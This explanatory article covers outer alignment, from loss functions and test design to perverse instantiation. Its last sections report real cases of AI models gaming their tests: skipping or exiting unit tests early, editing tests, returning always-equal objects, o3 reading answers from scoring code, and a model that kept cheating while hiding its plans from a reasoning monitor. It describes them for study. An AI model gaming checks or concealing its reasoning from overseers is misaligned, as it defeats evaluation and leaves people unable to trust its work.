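# Outer alignment: designing tests and utility functions that capture what we want from AI

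## What problem does "outer alignment" name?

Outer alignment is the problem of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system an objective that agrees with what its designers want. It is one part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem exists because engineers shape a modern AI system's behaviour by writing down a way to score it, rather than by programming it line by line. A training procedure then adjusts the system until it scores well, even where the score differs from what the designers want.

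The term dates from 2019, but the worry is much older. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, illustrate it with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that this included his food and drink.

### Training as a search

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the model has to turn into a single answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Every setting of the parameters gives a different candidate model, and almost all of them are useless. To choose among them, the engineer defines a loss function, which measures how badly each candidate's answers match a set of labelled pictures. A higher loss means a worse match, so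 training searches for a candidate with a low loss.

Nobody can try all the candidates, so the search proceeds by small improvements, usually with a method called gradient descent. Hanada compares it to finding the lowest point of a landscape in complete darkness with the help of a ball: put the ball down, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. The parameters are the ball's position and the loss is its height. Write J for the loss, θᵢ for one of the parameters and ε for a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step then replaces θᵢ by

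θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

The derivative ∂J/∂θᵢ measures how steeply the loss rises as θᵢ grows. If ε is small enough, subtracting ε times this derivative from each θᵢ lowers the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the squared derivatives. Repeating this step can still end at a local minimum that is not the lowest possible loss.

This rule doesn't refer to cats, dogs or the engineer's purpose, so that purpose can affect the result only through choices made beforehand, above all the loss function and the data. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) therefore counts both as parts of the objective. It gives the example of a cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields, which may learn to rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand, even if its loss function is well chosen.

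The same picture applies to the stages of training a large language model. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually came next. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how far the model's answers are from a set of correct ones. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts tasks and a reward function scores the results. Training pushes this score up, whereas it pushes a loss down. Here the search selects a policy, a rule for what the system does in each situation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe this kind of optimisation as a process that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends towards higher reward, but is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. Below, "objective" means whatever does the scoring, and "optimisation pressure" means how hard the search selects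 for a high score.

### Two ways for a cleaning robot to fail

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates much of its argument with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Suppose the robot earns one point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. The intended goal, meaning what the designers want whether or not anyone has written it down, is a clean office. The objective is the number of pieces it bins. The robot's behaviour can depart from either.

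Suppose a robot gets one point for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin, and twenty pieces lie on the floor. If it bins them all and stops, it scores 20. If it then tips the bin over and bins them again, it scores 40, and with three tippings it scores 80. Amodei and colleagues foresaw that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create work for itself in this way. Better training would not help, because a more thorough search is more likely to find the trick. The robot has learned what the reward specifies, so the fault lies in the reward. Amodei and colleagues classify this as a wrong objective, one that leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Krakovna and colleagues call behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome specification gaming. It is also commonly called reward hacking.

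The obvious fix is to reward the robot when it sees no mess in the office. It can then get the full reward by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something opaque. If the designers instead reward it for each litre of bleach it uses, because a robot that cleans more usually uses more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. This last case is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes for it.

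Amodei and colleagues think that wrong objectives have general causes beyond careless design, and the cleaning robot illustrates one. Its owner cares about something like how happy they would be with the office after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every trial in training, so the designers use a proxy, an objective that stands in for a goal they cannot measure or write down. One proxy is whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. This is easy to check, but the robot can make the answer "no" without cleaning anything.

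Now suppose that the robot is trained with the original reward, that the bin is bolted to the wall so the robot cannot tip it, and that all the rubbish in the training office is crumpled white paper. The rules "put rubbish in the bin" and "put white paper in the bin" earn identical points there, so training does not favour either one, and the robot learns the rule about paper. In a new office, it leaves the banana skins on the floor and bins the contracts. The robot now does badly on the reward it was trained with, which gives points for binning the skins and none for the contracts, so the fault this time is in what the robot learned.

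Researchers have produced this kind of failure in experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a video game agent rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but went to where the coin used to be. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give further examples from several domains and stress that such failures can occur even when the specification is correct. These failures differ from ordinary incompetence because the agent still acts skilfully. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this difference with another game, in which an agent learned to gather keys and open boxes in levels with more boxes than keys. In levels with more keys than boxes, it kept competently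 collecting keys, most of which were no longer useful.

We can roughly tell the two kinds of fault apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour against the objective as written. A high score suggests a fault in the objective, and a low score suggests a fault in the learning. The robot that tips its bin scores very well, and the robot that hunts for white paper scores poorly in the new office. This check does not sort every case cleanly. A better reward would have penalised the second robot for throwing away contracts, so the contracts were lost partly because of the reward and partly because of the learning.

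### Where the term comes from

By 2018, DeepMind researchers had named the three things that differ in the cleaning robot example. According to Analytics India Magazine, they distinguished between an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour").

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed learning the objective from people instead of writing it by hand. A user gives feedback on what the system does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to score well by the reward model. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and either part can fail. Leike and colleagues called a failure in the second part the "reward-result gap". It could be found by using inverse reinforcement learning to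 work out which reward function the trained system's behaviour appears to maximise, then comparing that function with the reward model. The gap can remain even when the reward model is right, for instance because rewards come too rarely for the system to learn from them or because the system explores too little to discover the best policy.

By this definition, the robot that hunts for paper shows a reward-result gap, but the robot that tips its bin does not, because its behaviour fits its reward perfectly. Leike and colleagues classify problems like the second robot's separately, as reward hacking.

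*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) took up the reward-result gap and introduced the terms now in use, "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". It calls the criterion that training uses to select among models the base objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the goal that the trained model itself pursues, which the paper calls the mesa-objective, from a Greek word it gives as the opposite of "meta". The terms refer to where each gap lies, since the inner gap is entirely inside the machine-learning system and the outer gap is between the system and the people outside it. Hubinger and colleagues also define the reward-result gap more loosely than the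 paper that introduced it, as a difference between what a system does and what its programmers want. Their definition covers both of the robot's failures.

| | Robot that hunts for paper | Hubinger and colleagues | DeepMind, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | A clean office | Intended goal | Ideal specification |
| What training scores | Pieces of rubbish put in the bin | Base objective | Design specification |
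| What the system pursues | White paper in the bin | Mesa-objective | – |
| What its behaviour shows | Contracts binned, banana skins left | Behavioural objective | Revealed specification |

In the strict 2019 sense, a system has a mesa-objective only if it is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible actions or plans and picks those that score high by its own internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues contrast this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because somebody designed it to, and which doesn't search for anything. If the cleaning robot merely reaches for anything white by reflex, it has learned the wrong thing, but it has no mesa-objective and, strictly, no inner alignment problem. In looser use, inner alignment means agreement between the goal a trained system pursues and the objective of its training, however the system works inside.

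Evan Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP why a good objective does not solve inner alignment. A model trained on mazes with a green arrow at the exit behaves the same in every training maze whether its goal is to reach the exit or the arrow, so no score of that behaviour can distinguish the two goals. Which one the model learns depends on the training procedure's biases, such as a bias towards simpler solutions. Solving inner alignment would not remove the need for a good objective either, since a robot that fully adopted the original reward as its goal would aim to tip its bin.

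Other authors make much the same distinction in different terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the terms goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls them specification failures and generalization failures, and separates them because their technical remedies tend to differ. The forum LessWrong equates outer alignment with the "reward misspecification problem", though it warns that experienced researchers often cannot tell an outer failure from an inner one, and some doubt that the distinction is sound. The 2019 definition also leaves open how to measure the outer gap, and stricter definitions have since tried to settle this.

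The term doesn't cover the question of whose wishes count. Leike and colleagues explicitly set that question aside, along with how to weigh one user's preferences against another's, and consider only one system with one user. If the office has a manager who wants clear desks and a clerk who wants his papers left alone, somebody has to decide between them before the problem of outer alignment begins.

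### An objective, a test, a ranking

The problem as described so far is to find an objective such that whatever scores well on it is what the designers want. Another version is to design a test, a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate system or solution, so that only acceptable candidates pass. A third is to find a utility function that assigns numbers to possible worlds and ranks them in the order people would prefer.

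These versions are closely related, since a test is an objective with only two scores. Leike and colleagues use a test to argue that a suitable reward function must exist in principle. The function rewards the system only while its history is among the acceptable courses of action. Nobody knows how to list all of those, so the argument gives no way to construct the function.

Some tasks have a faithful test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that if the aim is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker accepts just what the designers want, and the outer gap disappears. "Drive safely and comfortably" has no such checker. Developers of self-driving cars may train a system to imitate human drivers, but the system can then improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people steer on wide, empty roads while it gets worse at rare hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua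 would replace the single average with many separate requirements, each with its own pass mark, so that better performance on easy roads cannot make up for a failure at a hazard.

The ranking version makes clear that a score matters because of how it orders the options. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore beats cleaning the bedroom and kitchen by 1 to 0 under the reward, but loses by 1 to 2 under the owner's values. Because the two scores rank these policies in opposite orders, a search that follows the reward can move from the better policy to the worse.

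Skalse and colleagues rank policies, whereas a utility function ranks possible worlds. A possible world here is a complete way things could turn out, including the whole course of events. The course of events matters because the cleaning robot can end the night with a clean floor and twenty pieces of rubbish in its bin whether or not it spent the evening tipping the bin over. A ranking based only on the state of the office next morning would rank both evenings equally.

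## What would a test have to do so that only the systems we want can pass it?

Suppose a company generates many candidate programs for its office-cleaning robot, puts them through a test, and installs one that passes. Let C be the set of all candidates, W the set of candidates the company would be content to have in its office, and A the set of those that pass the test. Ideally, A and W would be the same set.

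The candidates that pass the test can differ from the ones the company wants in two ways. A false pass is a candidate that passes the test but that the company does not want. If the test checks for visible dirt, a robot that throws a sheet over the mess is a false pass. A false rejection is a candidate that the company wants but that fails the test, such as a robot that cleans well but leaves an old stain that no cleaner could have removed.

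These errors do not cost the same. If the test rejects ninety-nine good robots and accepts the hundredth, the company has wasted some time and still owns a good robot. If the test accepts all hundred and one bad robot besides, the company may install the bad one. For the company to choose safely, A has to contain at least one candidate and nothing outside W:

A ≠ ∅ and A ⊆ W

Ensuring that only the systems we want pass a test is much harder when a computer searches for systems that pass it. If an inspector examines a single robot from a careful engineer, a loophole in the inspection can be harmless, because that robot probably does not use it. A computer that tries a million robots will probably try some that do, and it stops at the first robot that passes, whether or not that robot is a good one.

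In chess, as in the theorem-proving of section 1, A and W are easy to match. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that a player who cares only about winning can score every won position 1, every lost position −1 and every other position 0.

Accepting only solutions that the designers have already thought of removes much of the reason for searching, even if it might prevent false passes. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, and one of its moves astonished its designers. The program estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner uses the move to criticise defining a bad solution as an "unintended" one, since nobody can search for an unknown solution and already intend it. He suspects that people confuse "unintended" with "unanticipated".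 W therefore has to mean the candidates that the designers would accept once they understood them, including some that would surprise them.

### Why an accurate test can still pick the wrong system

Suppose the company wants 100 of 1,000,000 candidate robots. The test accepts all 100, but it also accepts 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000. The test is right about 99.9% of all candidates, but the company wants only about 9% of the robots that pass.

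This happens because good candidates are so rare. If f is the share of unwanted candidates that pass, the share of good robots among those that pass is

100 / (100 + f × 999,900)

| Share of unwanted candidates that pass | Unwanted candidates that pass | All that pass | Share of these that the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 200 | 50% |
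| 0.001% | about 10 | about 110 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | about 1 | about 101 | 99% |

A test ten times as strict gives the company only even odds of getting a good robot. Stricter tests also tend to reject more good candidates. If this one rejected half of the good robots, 50 good and 100 bad ones would pass, and the company would get a good robot one time in three. That is still much better than one time in eleven, so the extra false rejections are worth accepting.

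We can make a stricter test by combining two. If each lets through 0.1% of the unwanted candidates and their mistakes are independent, only about one unwanted candidate in a million passes both. But their mistakes may well not be independent. If both tests use a camera to check the floor, the robot that throws a sheet over the mess passes both, so the second test adds little.

Real searches also have far more than a million candidates. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, counts the candidates for a program that sorts small pictures into two groups. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A sorting rule gives each of them a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled picture in a test halves the number of rules that fit, so a million labelled pictures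 still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) rules.

Such numbers measure how many bad candidates pass, but not how often training produces one. If training is ten times as likely to produce each good robot as each bad one, the chance of getting a good robot in the original example rises from one in eleven to one in two. Researchers call a learning method's tendency to favour some candidates over others its inductive bias, and Yudkowsky concludes that learning from labelled examples depends almost entirely on it.

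### Selection without cheating

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Confucianism in AI Alignment* (2020) that finding honest candidates would not be enough to prevent systems from passing a test through a loophole.

Wentworth imagines a large company, BigCo, that puts would-be managers through exercises and simulations and promotes those who do best. The exercises measure management skill imperfectly, and within a few years the top scorers are people who game the rules. He compares two responses, named after simplified versions of two ancient Chinese schools of thought. The Confucian response is that candidates should be virtuous and not abuse the rules, while the Legalist response is that the company should write rules that are harder to abuse.

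Wentworth then assumes that the Confucians get what they want and every candidate ignores the incentives, conscious and unconscious, that the rules create. The rules still decide whom the company promotes. Suppose one exercise gives higher marks to longer memos. Anna writes long memos because she thinks best on paper, while Ben spends the same hour talking to his team. Neither is trying to game the exercise, but BigCo promotes Anna, and over the years it fills its management with people who write long memos.

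One commenter on the post compared the problem to hiring. Some charities attract applicants who want the job only if they are the best person for it. Their interviewers don't have to worry much about deliberate tricks, but they still find it hard to measure an applicant's strengths.

Machine learning selects parameter settings by their scores, much as BigCo selects managers. Some researchers fear that training will produce a model that searches internally for ways to exploit its own training, and they look for ways to prevent or reform such models. Wentworth calls this the "generalized Confucianist" approach. But a model's score depends on what it does, not on whether it searches internally. If a scheming model can earn a high score by some bad behaviour, a model that behaves the same way by accident earns the same score. Removing the schemers would therefore leave the accidental cases in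 place, while fixing the selection rule would deal with both.

The fixed rule would have to meet a very demanding condition. As Wentworth puts it, outer alignment contains an implicit "for all":

for every parameter setting θ, if θ scores high, then θ performs well in practice

This is the condition A ⊆ W again, and a single false pass violates it. The condition also covers performance after training. Under the 2019 definitions, the robot in section 1 that hunts for white paper was mainly a failure of inner alignment. By Wentworth's standard, its training score was a bad test, because the robot passed it but failed after training. He concludes that outer alignment is much harder than many people imagine.

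### What commenters objected

One commenter objected that telling people to make the right rules is like telling programmers to make correct software, and that Confucians could just as well say "make the values right". Wentworth strongly agreed and said this was the main way his post was unpolished. He still held that if a selection process accepts a scheming model with bad behaviour, it will also accept models that behave just as badly without scheming, so the problem is that bad behaviour can score highly.

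The comparison with software may understate the Legalist's problem. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets a precise specification, but we don't have a precise specification of what we want from AI.

The same commenter doubted that rules would work for AI when they have failed for people. Wentworth answered that AI designers, unlike employers, can choose a system's entire training environment, copy the system at will, and find out afterwards what it did. He added that people often keep bad rules because those in charge do not want better ones. He agreed, though, that clever incentives for opaque systems would probably fail without a full theory of alignment and human values. He thought such a theory was likely within reach, but the post does not supply one.

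The "for all" condition may also be too strict, as Wentworth himself points out, since no search examines every candidate. In practice, the outcome depends on how much of the parameter space leads training to each kind of bad candidate. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 false passes in the earlier example are schemers and 100 misbehave by accident. Removing the schemers leaves 100 good candidates and 100 bad ones, which helps as much as making the test ten times as strict. If only 100 are schemers, removing them leaves 900 bad candidates, and the share of good ones rises only from 9% to 10%. Wentworth accepts that the Confucian approach makes much more sense if most gaming is intentional, or if accidental gaming is usually mild. He adds that nobody really knows how to tell how much of a parameter space malicious agents take up.

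The most serious objection is that a candidate can fake good behavior during the test. A commenter imagined training a self-driving car in a simulator so realistic that only an expert would notice that the water drops are perfectly spherical. No matter how small the difference from the real world, some possible driver would behave well in the simulator and badly on the road. Similarly, a company that asks would-be managers to display benevolent leadership cannot tell a benevolent leader from a sociopath who can act nice for the test.

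Suppose a test's verdict depends only on what a candidate does in the situations the test covers. For any good candidate, there is a possible twin that does exactly the same in those situations and something terrible in all others, and the test must give both the same verdict. If it accepts them, A is no longer inside W. If it rejects every candidate that has such a twin, it rejects all candidates, and A is empty. So if the search can reach the twins, no test of this kind meets both conditions.

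Testing on fresh examples doesn't help if they come from the same source as the old ones. Yudkowsky retells an old story, whose original source he could not find, about a neural network for spotting camouflaged tanks. It sorted 100 fresh photographs correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. Like section 1's cow detector, it had learned the background. All the researchers' tank photographs, old and fresh, were taken on cloudy days, and all the others were taken on sunny days.

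In his post, Wentworth already counts this kind of failure as a fault in the test, but that does not tell anyone how to build a better one. The commenter who raised the self-driving car concluded that some part of the design has to favour good candidates without help from training data. Another suggested looking inside the model for patterns of activity that would lead to bad behaviour, even if nobody knows which input would trigger them. Replying to a related comment, Wentworth said he would rather not run open-ended searches through possible policies, but he thought that if people do run them, they should select on behaviour rather than internal structure.

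Another commenter saw no hope in relying on rules alone, because that would mean fighting the AI at every step. The commenter thought an AI with the right principles could be trusted in new situations. Wentworth said he was not proposing rules as the answer to all of alignment. His argument applies to goals that arise during training, which designers cannot choose directly.

### Tests that look at the outcome itself

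Suppose a system can't pass the test by pretending, because the test checks what actually happens in the world. Yudkowsky imagined a device that works this way, the Outcome Pump, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It contains no intelligence, only a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so its user only experiences futures that pass the test.

The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. He identifies her to the pump with a photograph and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button, and it makes any future in which the user presses that button extremely unlikely. As he reaches for it, a burning beam falls on him. The button was supposed to rule out futures the user would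 regret, but it doesn't rule out those in which he cannot press it.

Yudkowsky argues that asking for the mother to be out of the building sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would hate. A human rescuer would not think of getting her out by blowing up the building.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such cases "perverse instantiations" in *Is the Default Outcome Doom?*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A perverse instantiation satisfies the criteria of an AI's final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. Bostrom's examples assume a superintelligence that nobody can stop. The table lists them with examples from Yudkowsky, including one that Yudkowsky raised as an objection to proposals by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard.

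| Test | Unwanted solution that passes | Patch | What passes the patched test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother is far from the centre of the building | An explosion throws her body into the air | The building must not explode | She falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck | Yudkowsky |
| People smile | The AI paralyses their faces into constant smiles | No direct interference with facial muscles | The AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles | Bostrom |
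| A trained recogniser detects human happiness | Tiny molecular smiley faces fill the galaxy | People's agreement keeps updating what counts as happiness | Vast numbers of objects that resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" | Yudkowsky, on Hibbard |
| There are at least a million paperclips | The AI keeps making more in case it has miscounted | There are exactly a million | The AI counts and inspects them for ever, and builds more computers to check its reasoning | Bostrom |
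| There are between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips | The AI still counts them for ever | Accept any plan with a 95% chance of success | A plan that makes success as likely as possible, at any cost | Bostrom |

The paperclip cases depend on a sensible reasoner never being completely certain. Suppose that after one count the AI puts the chance of a mistake at one in a billion, and that another count would halve it. The goal includes no penalty for counting, so counting again is slightly better than stopping, and the same is true after every later count. The 95% rule removes this reason to continue, but it accepts every plan above the threshold, including the most extreme. Bostrom points out that the AI may not come across a modest plan first.

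In 2001, Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learn as the values of more intelligent machines. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that the objection to this proposal made no sense, because Yudkowsky's scenario requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He said that even simple neural networks can learn to tell the difference.

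Yudkowsky answers that noticing a difference between two things does not settle whether they belong in the same category. If the training examples are smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits them just as well as a rule that does not. Someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. In an email to Hibbard, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that people could not correct the error in time. While the AI is weak, it cannot make molecular faces, so nobody shows it that they do not count as smiles. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs a few people's frowns.

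Hibbard has a good case that his designers could stop smiley faces from passing as smiles by adding pictures of them to the training examples, labelled "not a smile". Yudkowsky's stronger argument assumes that the recogniser identifies human smiles perfectly. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well, but a powerful one can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser would be correct to count these as smiles, so the fault lies in testing for smiles at all.

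Testing for happiness itself may be no better. In Bostrom's first example, a system passes by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. It would be more efficient to copy people's minds into a computer, record one minute of ecstasy and replay it for ever, provided that the copies still counted as "us".

Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might know that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, and that goal does not refer to what the programmers meant. In the terms used here, the AI may be able to work out exactly what is in W, while its objective still rewards everything in A. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, which rejects the reading that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. The post is about how complicated those values are, and so how much an AI would have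 to want, rather than what it could predict. Bostrom leaves open whether a goal that refers to what the programmers meant would do better.

### Can enough patches close the gap?

Jared Moore and David Gottlieb turned patching into a classroom game at Stanford. In *Alignment*, their slides for the class, a red team looks for ways to fulfil a specification maliciously, and a blue team rewrites it to keep its original purpose. One specification is to make the worst-off people as well-off as possible. A red team might propose killing whoever is worst off, which would raise the lowest remaining level of welfare. If the blue team then forbids killing, the red team can propose preventing the birth of anyone likely to have a hard life.

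Adding conditions works for some small tasks. For stacking a red Lego block on a blue one, Krakovna and colleagues list only a few requirements, about which way up the red block is and whether it lines up with the blue one. The burning building is harder because the son cares about many other things, such as whether his mother is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether the family dog dies fetching help. To exclude every bad rescue separately, he would have to write down his judgement of every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

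That conclusion is too strong if "safe" means likely to turn out well. If the pump only checks whether the mother is outside within twenty minutes, with no bonus for distance, the futures that pass keep their original odds relative to each other. If firefighters had a one in ten chance of saving her and an explosion had a one in 100,000 chance, this pump produces the explosion about once in 10,000 uses. If no firefighters are near and the chance of a rescue is one in a million, it produces the explosion ten times out of eleven, the same odds as in the example of the million robots. The pump in the story is more dangerous because it also makes a future more likely the farther away she ends up.

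So showing that a bad solution would pass does not show that a search would find it. John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's argument for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote that he did not know what to make of so many far-fetched possibilities, which might or might not become probable once an advanced AI exists.

One proposal tries to end the patching with a single broad condition. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, suggested the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing people, disturbing the world or in any way preventing it "from going on as usual". The commenter argued that this goal has no perverse instantiation, because any such outcome would stop the world from going on as usual. The commenter added that an AI unable to understand that condition could not be expected to understand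 "make 10 paperclips" either.

The proposal rules out every disaster in the table, as long as whatever applies the test interprets "as usual" the way the commenter does. But making ten paperclips uses wire and electricity that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so no plan passes on a strict reading. A looser reading still requires someone to decide which changes to the world are small enough to ignore.

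## Which unwanted solutions have passed real tests?

The exploding building and the molecular smiley faces are imaginary, and a search would not always find a solution that could pass the test. But researchers have recorded many unwanted solutions that real searches did find. For each one, we can ask what the designers wanted, what the test measured, what solution passed, how someone noticed the problem, and what fixed it, if anything did.

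### From a racing boat to a sorting program

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to finish the race ahead of the other boats, but the reward they used was the game's score, which goes up when a player hits targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Anyone who watched it play could see the fault. The researchers suggested learning the reward from human demonstrations or feedback instead.

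Human feedback has loopholes too. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which was better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

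A reward model trained to predict such judgements can have stranger faults. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a case that OpenAI published in April 2026. A reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures than to similar answers that did not. The models that OpenAI trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on their outputs, so several models mentioned creatures too often. A slight preference for overconfident answers would be much harder to spot than a preference for goblins.

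*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. In one, researchers used GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving changes to it, on a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains no numbers out of order. Checking that the output has the same numbers as the input would close this loophole. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its rivals. The sudden appearance of so many perfect scores made the researchers suspicious, and they inspected the programs and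 found them still broken.

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind has kept a public list of such cases since 2018, and it had about 60 entries when she and her colleagues described it in 2020. The list is good evidence that ordinary searches find loopholes in many kinds of test. It can't be used to estimate how often they do, because it leaves out the tests that worked.

### Language models and unit tests

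A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A test of a sorting function might check that it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. Developers train language models on coding tasks partly because such tests make answers easy to score. The developers want code that does what the task description asks on every input, but the tests check only a few inputs.

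*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes two tricks that a reasoning model found in this kind of training. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking before it answers. This one could make the program exit with a success code before all the tests had run, or raise an error that makes the testing software skip a test. Both tricks worked on many tasks. The researchers had a second model read the first one's written thinking, where plans to cheat often appeared in plain words. This monitor caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

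Researchers then tried to stop the cheating by having a monitor read the model's reasoning and making its output part of the reward, so that training penalised any written plan to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. The new reward also had a loophole, since a model could avoid the penalty by leaving its plans out of its reasoning.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour in models from several developers. METR measures what AI systems can do, and many of its tasks are scored by code rather than by human graders. One task was to speed up some code for graphics chips. Instead, OpenAI's o3 searched the running scoring program for the correct answer the program had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off a step the program needed to time the code correctly.

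The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. On RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%). On a larger and more varied set, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). The rate was probably higher on RE-Bench because its tasks let the model see the scoring code, which makes loopholes easier to exploit.

When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users did not want them, so misunderstanding does not explain these cases. This fits Bostrom's point that a system can know what its designers meant while its objective rewards something else. Whether such models come to seek reward for its own sake is a separate question. Asking for better behaviour did not reliably help. In one comparison reported by MIRI, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked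 for only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

### Tests that no honest answer can pass

False passes are usually hard to count, because somebody has to inspect each passing answer and decide whether it is genuine. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the task description. One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k equal to 3, these are 12 and 18, so the right answer is 2. The altered test passes only programs that return 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description over the tests, so a model whose program passes must have broken them. In the terms of section 2, the set of programs that pass and the set that the designers want do not overlap.

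The tasks come from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which consists of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which a model must fix real faults in large software projects. For each task, a language model made one version with a single wrong expected value and another with two tests that contradict each other. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original human fix nor an empty change could pass the altered tests. They discarded 8.8% of the single-error versions and 3.4% of the contradictory ones because at least one of the two did pass.

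GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, passed 76% of the single-error SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the contradictory ones. On the single-error LiveCodeBench tasks it passed only 2.9%. The models in the study used four methods:

- They edited the tests, although the instructions told them not to.
- They returned a special object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison succeeded.
- They counted how many times the tests had called a function, and gave different answers to the same input on different calls.
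- They recognised the particular input in a test and returned the value it expected.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14% of the cases where they cheated. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs. Making the test files read-only therefore works well against a model that mostly edits tests, but does nothing to stop one that recognises the test inputs.

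Zhong and colleagues also measured how other changes to the set-up affected cheating on the contradictory tasks.

| Change to the set-up | Benchmark | Model | Cheating without the change | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strict prompt to stop and report flawed tests | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| The same prompt | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
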